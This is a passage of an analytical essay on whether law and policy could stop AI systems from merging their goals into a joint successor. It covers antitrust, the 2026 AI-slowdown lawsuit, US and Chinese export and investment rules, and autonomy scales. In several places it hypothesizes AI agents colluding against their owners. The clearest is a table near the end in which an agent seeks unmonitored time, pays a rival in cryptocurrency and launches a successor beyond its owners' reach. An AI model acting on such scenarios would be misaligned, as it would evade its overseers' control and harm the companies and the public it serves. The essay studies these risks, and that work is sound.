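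The threat of a fine deters the AI only if the AI cares about the company's money. A system told to maximize profit might take a fine into account, but Prompers and colleagues warn that it could treat the law as a secondary constraint even when instructed to comply. A system with a goal of its own may not mind the fine at all. For example, B could accept a merger that gives its goal a weight of 0.42 in a successor that outlasts both companies, and leave its owner to pay the fine.

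An owner thus has good reason to limit its system's mandate in advance, and regulators encourage this. The CMA suggests writing explicit anti-collusion constraints into the instructions of pricing tools that use language models. Prompers and colleagues recommend human approval for high-risk actions and auditable logs. They add that a compliance programme may help show good governance, but the European Commission and the CMA won't reduce a fine because of it, so the owner needs the constraints to work.

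Leniency rules give owners more reason to watch for side deals. In the United States, the first company to report a cartel can avoid criminal prosecution and may owe its customers only their actual losses, which in the example means $12 a day instead of $36. An owner who discovers that its AI has made a deal must consider that the rival's owner may also find it and report first. The AI systems would have to include this possibility when estimating the risk of revocation, and in the earlier example A could tolerate a risk of only about 21 percent.

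Owners have much less reason to forbid silent coordination. If A learns to match B's high price without exchanging promises, A's owner earns more and has probably done nothing illegal under US law. Adam Cella, a lawyer for a congressional antitrust subcommittee, told the conference that companies' self-interest would ensure they know when their tools are colluding, but an owner who knows may decide not to stop it.

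## Can rival AI companies lawfully agree to slow down together?

In 2026 several leading AI companies publicly discussed slowing down together so that safety research could catch up. Subscribers sued the companies within a week of their best-known proposal. None of the companies proposed merging AI systems, but the dispute is the closest real test of whether the law stops rival owners of advanced AI from coordinating.

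### From an essay to a lawsuit

In June 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Later that month, Felstead replied in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against doing so.

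Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had. It didn't offer to pause alone, because that would only change which company was ahead. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, but no company paused. None could be confident that the others would follow, a commitment problem like those Fearon described between states.

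On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had become more worried because AI was speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to using outside evaluators. Amodei wanted the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

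Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed variations of the proposal within hours. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

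Four subscribers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in California on September 18. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, which makes a subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop.

The plaintiffs' evidence is unusual for a conspiracy case. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, found no internal documents or confidential witnesses in the complaint, only press reports and executives' public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, so that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also argue that Amodei asked for a waiver because he knew the plan was legally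 risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait shows intent.

The plaintiffs agree that AI development may need to slow down. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Such an objection would probably fail, because the Supreme Court has generally let rivals lobby the government together since 1961. The case depends on whether the companies agreed to slow down without waiting for the government.

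The executives' statements, as reported, set no speed limit or start date, so the companies can argue that they shared an opinion and never made a deal. Lehane's remark is harder to explain as an opinion, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without agreeing to limit anything.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In the latest reported ruling, a judge denied the company's bid to separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, November 16, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). A ruling of that kind doesn't decide whether the companies had an agreement or whether it would have been illegal.

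### Is slower progress a limit on output?

Agreements between rivals to produce less are usually illegal per se, like price-fixing. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause could count as such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

An agreement to slow down isn't exactly an agreement to restrict output. Suppose two companies each release a better model every four months and agree to do so every eight months instead. They can still serve as many customers as before, so their output hasn't fallen in the everyday sense. But subscribers wait longer for each improvement, and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead in the meantime.

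Governments have treated similar agreements as anticompetitive. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court ruled on the accusation. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. European law expressly bans agreements that limit "technical development". These cases concerned delays to safety improvements, though, whereas the AI companies say they want to slow down a technology because it is dangerous.

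The legal risk also depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume work once the danger is under control.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little antitrust risk because there is no agreement. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test still holds back another company's product. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk but is also the most likely to work. Felstead observes that the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also prove that rivals had made an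 agreement.

### Can safety justify the limit?

Courts are more lenient towards an ancillary restriction, meaning one that is a subordinate part of some lawful cooperation and reasonably necessary for it. They judge it under the rule of reason, which leaves room for a defence.

For example, two AI companies might build a shared testing centre and agree not to release a model during the six weeks it spends there. The delay is part of the testing, so they could plausibly call it ancillary. If they also agreed that neither would train a larger model for a year, they would have to explain why the testing centre needed that. Holland & Knight, a law firm, similarly distinguishes rivals who agree to slow down collectively from rivals who fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable. Amodei's plan could count as a collective slowdown, because the firm reads it as possibly limiting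 computing power for training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

The Supreme Court has been flexible about limits on output when an activity can't exist without joint rules. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), it applied the rule of reason to a college sports association's limits on how many football games appeared on television, since a league needs some common rules, but it still ruled against the association.

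Persuading a court to apply the rule of reason might not help the AI companies much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. AI companies could argue that a carefully tested model is a better product and that customers can't easily judge its safety, but engineers could say the same about a bridge, so this argument may not distinguish the companies' case.

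A group of defence lawyers in Washington, DC, together refused new cases until the city paid them more for representing poor defendants. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that their boycott was illegal per se, despite their good motives and even if better pay might have led to better representation.

Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat advanced AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states. These risks may deter a company from an agreement it could have defended successfully.

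### Protection short of an exemption

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research partnerships what Holland & Knight describes as partial protection. Judges must assess them under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government within 90 days of signing owe only actual damages if they lose, not three times as much. The Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's confidential information or results. A joint safety laboratory could therefore qualify, but a promise to delay each company's own next model probably wouldn't.

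Companies also used to have general guidelines, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024 without a replacement. The guidelines described "safety zones", including one for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market, but these never covered agreements that were illegal per se. The guidelines would have offered little protection to a formal pause by the leading AI companies. In early 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety.

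Companies that can't wait for general guidance can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a particular plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. According to Mondaq, agency guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, though judges may find it persuasive. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are private subscribers, so a favorable letter would not have prevented their lawsuit.

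In a 2014 policy statement that might serve as a template, the agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signs of a known threat, as long as they left out prices, output and strategic plans. AI companies could share reports of model failures on similar terms. But the statement doesn't cover information like release dates and spending on training, and an agreement to slow down would be hard to write without it.

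### Who would gain from an exemption?

Current and former antitrust officials were unenthusiastic about a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any leading AI company with a concern. Such a meeting may be useful, but it wouldn't prevent a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing.

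Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law already permits legitimate work on safety. This is a good answer for companies that want to share test results, but it's less helpful to a company that would like to slow down and expects its rivals to carry on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the leading AI companies had acknowledged this difficulty in a joint statement in July, which mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

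Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. The *Buist* plaintiffs similarly want each company to answer for what it releases, and call the pacing plan a "shortcut". If courts reliably made AI companies pay for the harm they caused, each would have a reason to be careful even when its rivals weren't. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so the threat of damages is weakest for the catastrophes that worry Amodei most.

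The current FTC chair, Andrew Ferguson, suspected the companies of protecting themselves from newcomers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, predicts that only rich, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. It also questions the independence of the evaluators and reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

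A post speaking for Anthropic, archived by The Code, replies that the company tries to slow the leaders and leave challengers free to catch up. It cites SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, which the post says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The post adds that slowing the best models hurts the leading companies' own business.

This answers the complaint about newcomers better than the complaint about a cartel, because a limit that applies only to the leaders could help smaller companies and still spare the leaders from competing with each other. The leaders might not lose money, either. Each spends heavily to avoid falling behind, and if they all slowed down at once, they could save some of that money without losing customers to one another. Their safety concerns may still be sincere, but these incentives explain why antitrust officials would hesitate to take the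 companies' word for it.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked outside antitrust specialists about the dispute for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One objected that even guidance should not weigh safety against harm to competition, because the engineers' case arguably rules out such weighing and the agencies have no expertise in it.

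### From slowing down to merging

The companies in the pacing dispute would keep their own products, prices and aims, and limit only how fast they improve their models. If two companies gave their AI systems a single goal, that goal could determine prices, research and release dates. The legal doubts about pacing should therefore apply more strongly to an AI merger where the systems make decisions about competing products. The merger would also be harder to justify if its main purpose were to make the systems more effective.

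Felstead's point about proof also applies to a value handshake. Each AI system would have reason to verify the other's goals and make the deal hard to break. If the systems kept records of those checks, a court would have better evidence of an agreement than the *Buist* plaintiffs have found in public statements.

So far the law has not stopped the companies from talking, as Lehane's remark shows. Legal risk may have discouraged a binding agreement on pace, but so may commercial rivalry and the difficulty of checking that every company has slowed down. Political support was also missing, since President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a "HOAX".

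Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering the companies to slow down. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring, but thinks it unlikely to happen soon. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Unlike a waiver, such a law would bind companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily.

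Informal support from the White House would give the companies much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity, because they hadn't used the specific procedure Congress had set out for getting it.

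The executive branch does have some formal powers to let rivals coordinate. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic, which gave them a defence against antitrust claims. It is uncertain whether a president could use the same law to let AI companies slow down together or merge their systems. An American exemption also wouldn't protect the companies from antitrust enforcement by the European Commission, and Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to take part in a slowdown.

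Antitrust law is therefore a much weaker barrier when a government wants companies to coordinate. A government that feared losing an AI race might refuse a pause, and for the same reasons it could exempt a merger of its own companies' systems from antitrust law, or order one.

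## How do national-security rules keep rival states' AI systems apart?

A government can order a merger only among AI systems within its reach. If system A belongs to an American company and system B to a Chinese one, two governments are involved, and each company would need permission from its own for most of what it contributed:

| What the merger would move | Main American rules | Main Chinese rules |
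|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Export licences, when the government demands them; trade-secret law | Licences for technologies on an official export list |
| Chips | Export licences for advanced chips, including some that Chinese companies rent abroad | Licences for goods on a control list |
| Data | Limits on giving Chinese companies bulk personal data | Security assessment before "important data" leaves the country |
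| Money and shares | Review of foreign purchases; limits on investing in Chinese AI | Security review of foreign investment |
| Command of weapons | Arms-export rules; a treaty or an act of Congress | Approval by the state and party leadership |

### Weights, chips and data

The United States seems to have no general export rule written for model weights, even though they are the easiest part of a merger to send and the hardest to take back. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced four months later that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

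A's owner would be unwise to take this as permission. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in 2026 the government put two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, under export controls for 18 days because it was worried about their capabilities. The government could do the same to A in the middle of a negotiation. If A's developers had built it for weapons, arms-export rules would also apply, and American policy is to refuse such exports to China.

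The rules on chips are more settled. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, and only with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A joint successor might avoid the problem by running in a third country, where no chip has to enter China. BIS closed much of that route on November 19. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), while the largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands.

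The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so putting a merger's successor in a separate company wouldn't do much to avoid it. Chips already in a data centre abroad can need fresh authorization if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and a merger could change their use without anyone touching the hardware.

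The rule governs chips that leave the United States, so it may not stop a successor that runs in Texas and works partly for a Chinese company. A court might also narrow the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for a statute to cover it.

A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 limits the data that American companies can give to Chinese-controlled ones. It covers, for example, health data on more than 10,000 Americans. A model can reproduce parts of its training data, so sending its weights may also send some of that data.

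China's rules would apply to B's contribution. Exporters need a licence for any technology on the restricted part of an official list. In 2020 the government added some AI technologies to that part, including the kind of personalized recommendation that TikTok uses. Under a 2021 law, companies also need a security assessment before they send "important data" abroad.

### Theft and private diplomacy

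If A sent its weights to B without its owner's consent, the owner might call it theft. The Economic Espionage Act sets a prison term of up to 15 years for the crime of taking a trade secret knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under this law for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

The law punishes people and companies that act knowingly, and knowledge would be hard to prove if A acted by itself. The Chinese company that owns B is in a weaker position, because it is also a crime to keep a trade secret while knowing that someone obtained it without authorization. It would be at risk from the moment it understood what B had received, though an American court could do little unless the company had staff or property outside China. If the owners approved the exchange, it would not be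 theft, but they would still need any required export licence.

The Logan Act, a US statute from 1799, prohibits citizens from dealing with a foreign government without permission in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. An AI system isn't a citizen, but an executive who used one to negotiate with the Chinese government could be breaking the law, because the Act covers indirect contact. The Act probably wouldn't deter anyone by itself, because prosecutors have brought only two indictments under it, the last in 1852, and neither led to a conviction. It doesn't cover ordinary business with a Chinese company unless that company is acting as the government's agent.

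### Who may buy whom

The companies might try to merge their businesses first, and the AI systems afterwards. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The president can block a deal on its advice, or undo one that has closed. A foreigner can gain control without buying shares, and a contract that let B's owner decide what A pursues might be enough. The committee could therefore probably review some AI mergers in which no stock changed hands.

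Companies have little chance of overturning a president's decision in court. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to respond, but did not review the president's judgment about the danger. China's foreign-investment law goes further and makes security-review decisions final.

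Since January 2025, the US Treasury has also barred Americans from investing in some Chinese companies that develop advanced AI.

### Meta and Manus

The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding. After a $75 million funding round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its offices in China and moved to Singapore. The move took it outside the American limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion in late December 2025.

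The American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI startup that was formally Singaporean. China began investigating the purchase in January. In March it barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, and on April 27 its main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered the parties to cancel the purchase. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as Liu (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus*.

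China based its claim on where the technology was built, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. Accounts differ on how much of the work remained in China. IBTimes UK places the development teams in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, while The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the core team had moved to Singapore.

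The companies unwound the deal even though Meta had already built Manus into its own systems. A person briefed on China's decision had told the *Financial Times* that "it's hard to unwind a done deal" and that the order was mostly a warning. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On August 11, Manus announced that it was becoming independent again and would delete data that some users had created since the day of the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

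A government that was neither the buyer nor the seller reversed a completed AI deal within eight months. It could do this partly because two of the founders were in China and couldn't leave. The assets were also fairly easy to separate. Manus worked largely by directing other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Meta probably gained no frontier model that it could have secretly kept. Meta's engineers still have what they learned, and in a joint successor trained by both sides, knowledge that can't be removed in this way would be most of the value.

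Governments therefore add to the risk of revocation. In the earlier example of A and B, no division of the gains works once each side's chance of revoking reaches about 25 percent. Suppose each side's company has a 15 percent chance of pulling out and its government, independently, has another 15 percent. Either risk alone is below that limit, but together they come to 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, so the merger fails.

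### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The first agreement between the leaders of the United States and China on military AI was narrow. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this, but it wasn't a treaty and included no way to check whether either side complied.

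Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin government talks about AI, and announced a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

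China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng would lead the AI dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, and that they had already held the first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Both men are economic officials and don't command any of the military systems that a merger might involve.

The incident channel needs more work before it can be useful. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that the US and China would each first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. One likely trigger for using the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest September results might be close to the most that US-China relations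 would allow.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi apparently went further. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that it "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first phrase covers far more than the second. China's Xinhua news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

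Taken literally, Bessent's version would stop the two countries from giving a joint successor command of their forces unless people approved its major actions. But a person who approves whatever the machine recommends could still count as "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could start doing this if nobody defines which decisions humans must make.

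None of these agreements lets one country inspect, correct or share the other's AI systems. They may also give both governments a common reason to prevent a merger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are coming to agree on a few dangers, one of which is a highly autonomous system that its operators can't control. If A and B merged without permission, both governments would see the merged system as that kind of danger, and they could use the incident channel to share information about it.

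### Can a government waive its own rules?

States are arguably the firmest barrier to a merger, because no court can reliably enforce agreements between them. If a company breaks a contract, the other side can sue. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between two states only if both consent. The UN Security Council is supposed to enforce the court's judgments, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A state that handed over its best AI system would have no one to appeal to if the other side took control of the merged system.

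States also fear subversion, and the inspection that a value handshake requires would increase that fear. Chinese companies already copy American models by distillation, training a new model on an existing one's answers. Just Security quotes congressional testimony that this has helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. If B could examine A's weights closely enough to verify A's goals, China might learn far more than it can from answers alone. China would have the same worry about B, and would also wonder whether A had used the inspection to plant something.

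However, governments can set aside almost every rule in the table. BIS reviews applications under its new chip rule case by case and already licenses the H200. The controls on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days. In 2024, Congress passed a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year, until a deal closed. Two companies that wanted to merge their AI systems would have to obey these laws, but two governments could license the exports, approve the investments and ignore the Sherman Act.

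The American president couldn't do all of this alone. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. Federal law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government commits to limiting its forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. A joint successor with authority over both arsenals would surely qualify. Presidents often avoid such requirements by making nonbinding political promises, as Trump and Biden both did with Xi, but such a promise is no use to an AI system that has to give up its resources first.

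In China, the Communist Party controls both the armed forces and the legislature that would ratify a treaty, so Xi would face fewer formal obstacles.

The law therefore does less to stop a merger that both states approve than one between companies. Such a merger is easier to approve, but it is no easier to trust, because a government that can waive a rule can also restore it. BIS could revoke a licence. A president can probably end a treaty without asking the Senate, as Jimmy Carter did with the defence treaty with Taiwan. When senators sued, the Supreme Court dismissed their case in 1979. B therefore faces the risk that the American government will approve the merger this year and abandon it after the next election. The lack of an authority above both states seems a more serious obstacle than the rules, since it would remain even if both governments waived all of them.

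### Merging at home

National-security concerns can also push together AI systems that are on the same side. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the rival Wright and Curtiss companies controlled the main aircraft patents, and the government pressed manufacturers to pool them. That December, President Wilson took control of the railways, and officials ran competing lines as a single system until 1920.

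A U.S. president who wanted to force AI companies to combine their models would need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. The Defense Production Act lets a president make companies put government contracts first and direct how they use scarce resources. That might be enough to move chips from one AI company to another, but the act doesn't clearly let a president order companies to combine their models. Congress could pass a new law quickly in a crisis, though, and China's 2010 mobilization law already lets the state requisition civilian property.

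Congress is considering a milder version. In July 2026, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect AI companies from antitrust claims when they work together against certain dangers, including the theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The companies could agree to delay a release if they notified the Justice Department first. Just Security, whose contributors helped develop an earlier version of the proposal, argues that its safeguards would make abuse highly unlikely. A company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce the listed risks, so the bill wouldn't protect a general merger of two companies' AI systems. But it would let American companies cooperate more closely to keep Chinese ones out.

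Forced consolidation would avoid most of the difficulties of a value handshake, because a government could replace every system in its country with copies of one model, as a company can after buying a competitor. If the United States and China both did this, today's many competing systems would become two, much like the two blocs in Dai's 2008 message.

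## How autonomous must an AI agent be to bargain for itself?

To bargain for itself, an AI system needs some freedom to choose its goals, as well as resources and a way to commit them. A system can work for days without supervision and still want only what its owner wants. It can then choose the means, such as which offers to make and when, but not the goals. Similarly, a lawyer settling a case may choose every tactic but still works for what her client wants. A government that replaced its country's AI systems with copies of one model would be relying on the copies to keep working only for what it wants.

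### From messenger to party

Suppose A's company and B's company each own a data centre and are thinking of pooling them. They have to agree on how to share the computing time. The ladder below follows this negotiation as A becomes more independent:

| What A can do | What happens in the negotiation | What A's owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Relay offers | A passes on B's offer of 45 percent of the time and returns with its owner's answer | Decide everything |
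| Bargain within a mandate | The owner will accept 50 percent or more, and A gets 53 | Change the limits |
| Choose the terms | Told to get the best deal for the company, A negotiates alone for four days and accepts 48 percent with priority at busy hours | Judge the deal by the company's interests and replace A |
| Pursue stable aims of its own | A wants computing time for a project nobody asked for, so it favors terms that leave some nights unmonitored | Retrain A or reject the deal, if it notices |
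| Pledge resources it controls | A pays B in cryptocurrency to agree to those nights | Take the money back, if it can find it |
| Make a commitment its owner can't undo | A and B start a joint successor on machines that neither company can reach | Very little |

A system doesn't have to acquire these kinds of autonomy in order. An agent that only relays offers could have aims of its own and slant its messages to serve them. A trading program can irreversibly spend its owner's cryptocurrency without having any aims.

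A value handshake requires A to have aims of its own, because otherwise A has nothing to contribute to the successor's goal. If A wants only what its owner wants, the deal is really between the two owners. A's aims also have to be stable. If a thousand copies of A want different things, or if next month's training changes what they want, B can't tell whom it is dealing with.

A also needs resources. In the earlier example, A can demand at least 0.48 because it could expect to win that much by fighting. If A controlled nothing, B would have no reason to give A's goal any weight. Access to enough computers might be sufficient, even if A doesn't legally own them.

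The commitment doesn't have to be perfect, but a small weekly risk adds up. Suppose the merger takes twelve weeks to become irreversible, and each week B's owner has a 2 percent chance of noticing it and taking everything back. The total risk is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22 percent, slightly more than the 21 percent A would accept.

If the owners approve the merger, they can provide the resources and the commitment, and A only needs the skill to find good terms. A merger without their knowledge requires much more of A, because it must also supply the resources and the commitment.

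### Autonomy levels and task lengths

Published measures of AI autonomy mostly concern how freely an agent can choose the means to a goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In the data-centre negotiation, a user acting as a consultant would tell A what the company needs and let A plan the talks. An approver would sign off on important steps. An observer could only read A's logs and press an emergency off-switch.

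Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that is skilled at negotiating can still be designed to ask its user before every offer, and a program that only does arithmetic can run all day unsupervised.

Even at the highest level, the agent is working on its user's request, and the user can still switch it off. The scale therefore ends at about the point where A chooses the terms. The scale also doesn't show whose aims A is pursuing, though Feng and colleagues worry about a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive approver to allow riskier actions.

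One proposal is for independent bodies to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Testers would first run the agent without help, then let a user approve its actions, then let the user give advice, and so on until the agent did well enough. B could learn from A's certificate how much human involvement to expect, but not what A would do with half of a joint successor.

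Companies have started to use this scale to manage risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts it for rating agents that companies build for themselves. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts it and treats who must approve an action separately from whether anyone can undo it. Even under close supervision, A could make an irreversible commitment if its owner approved the commitment without understanding it.

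METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long a model can act alone. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

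By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure well, and METR warned that task lengths above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

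Models did worse when success was harder to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Companies report that agents complete shorter tasks in their own work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that benchmark charts badly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

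The dispute matters for AI mergers because designing a joint successor would be a long task that is hard to check. But the dispute is about skill, and a skilled model may not have aims of its own. The testers or the company set the goal of every task, so a model could complete a year's work and still have nothing of its own to bargain for. A much weaker model might have such an aim but lack the skill to bargain for it successfully.

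### When cooperation doesn't help the owners

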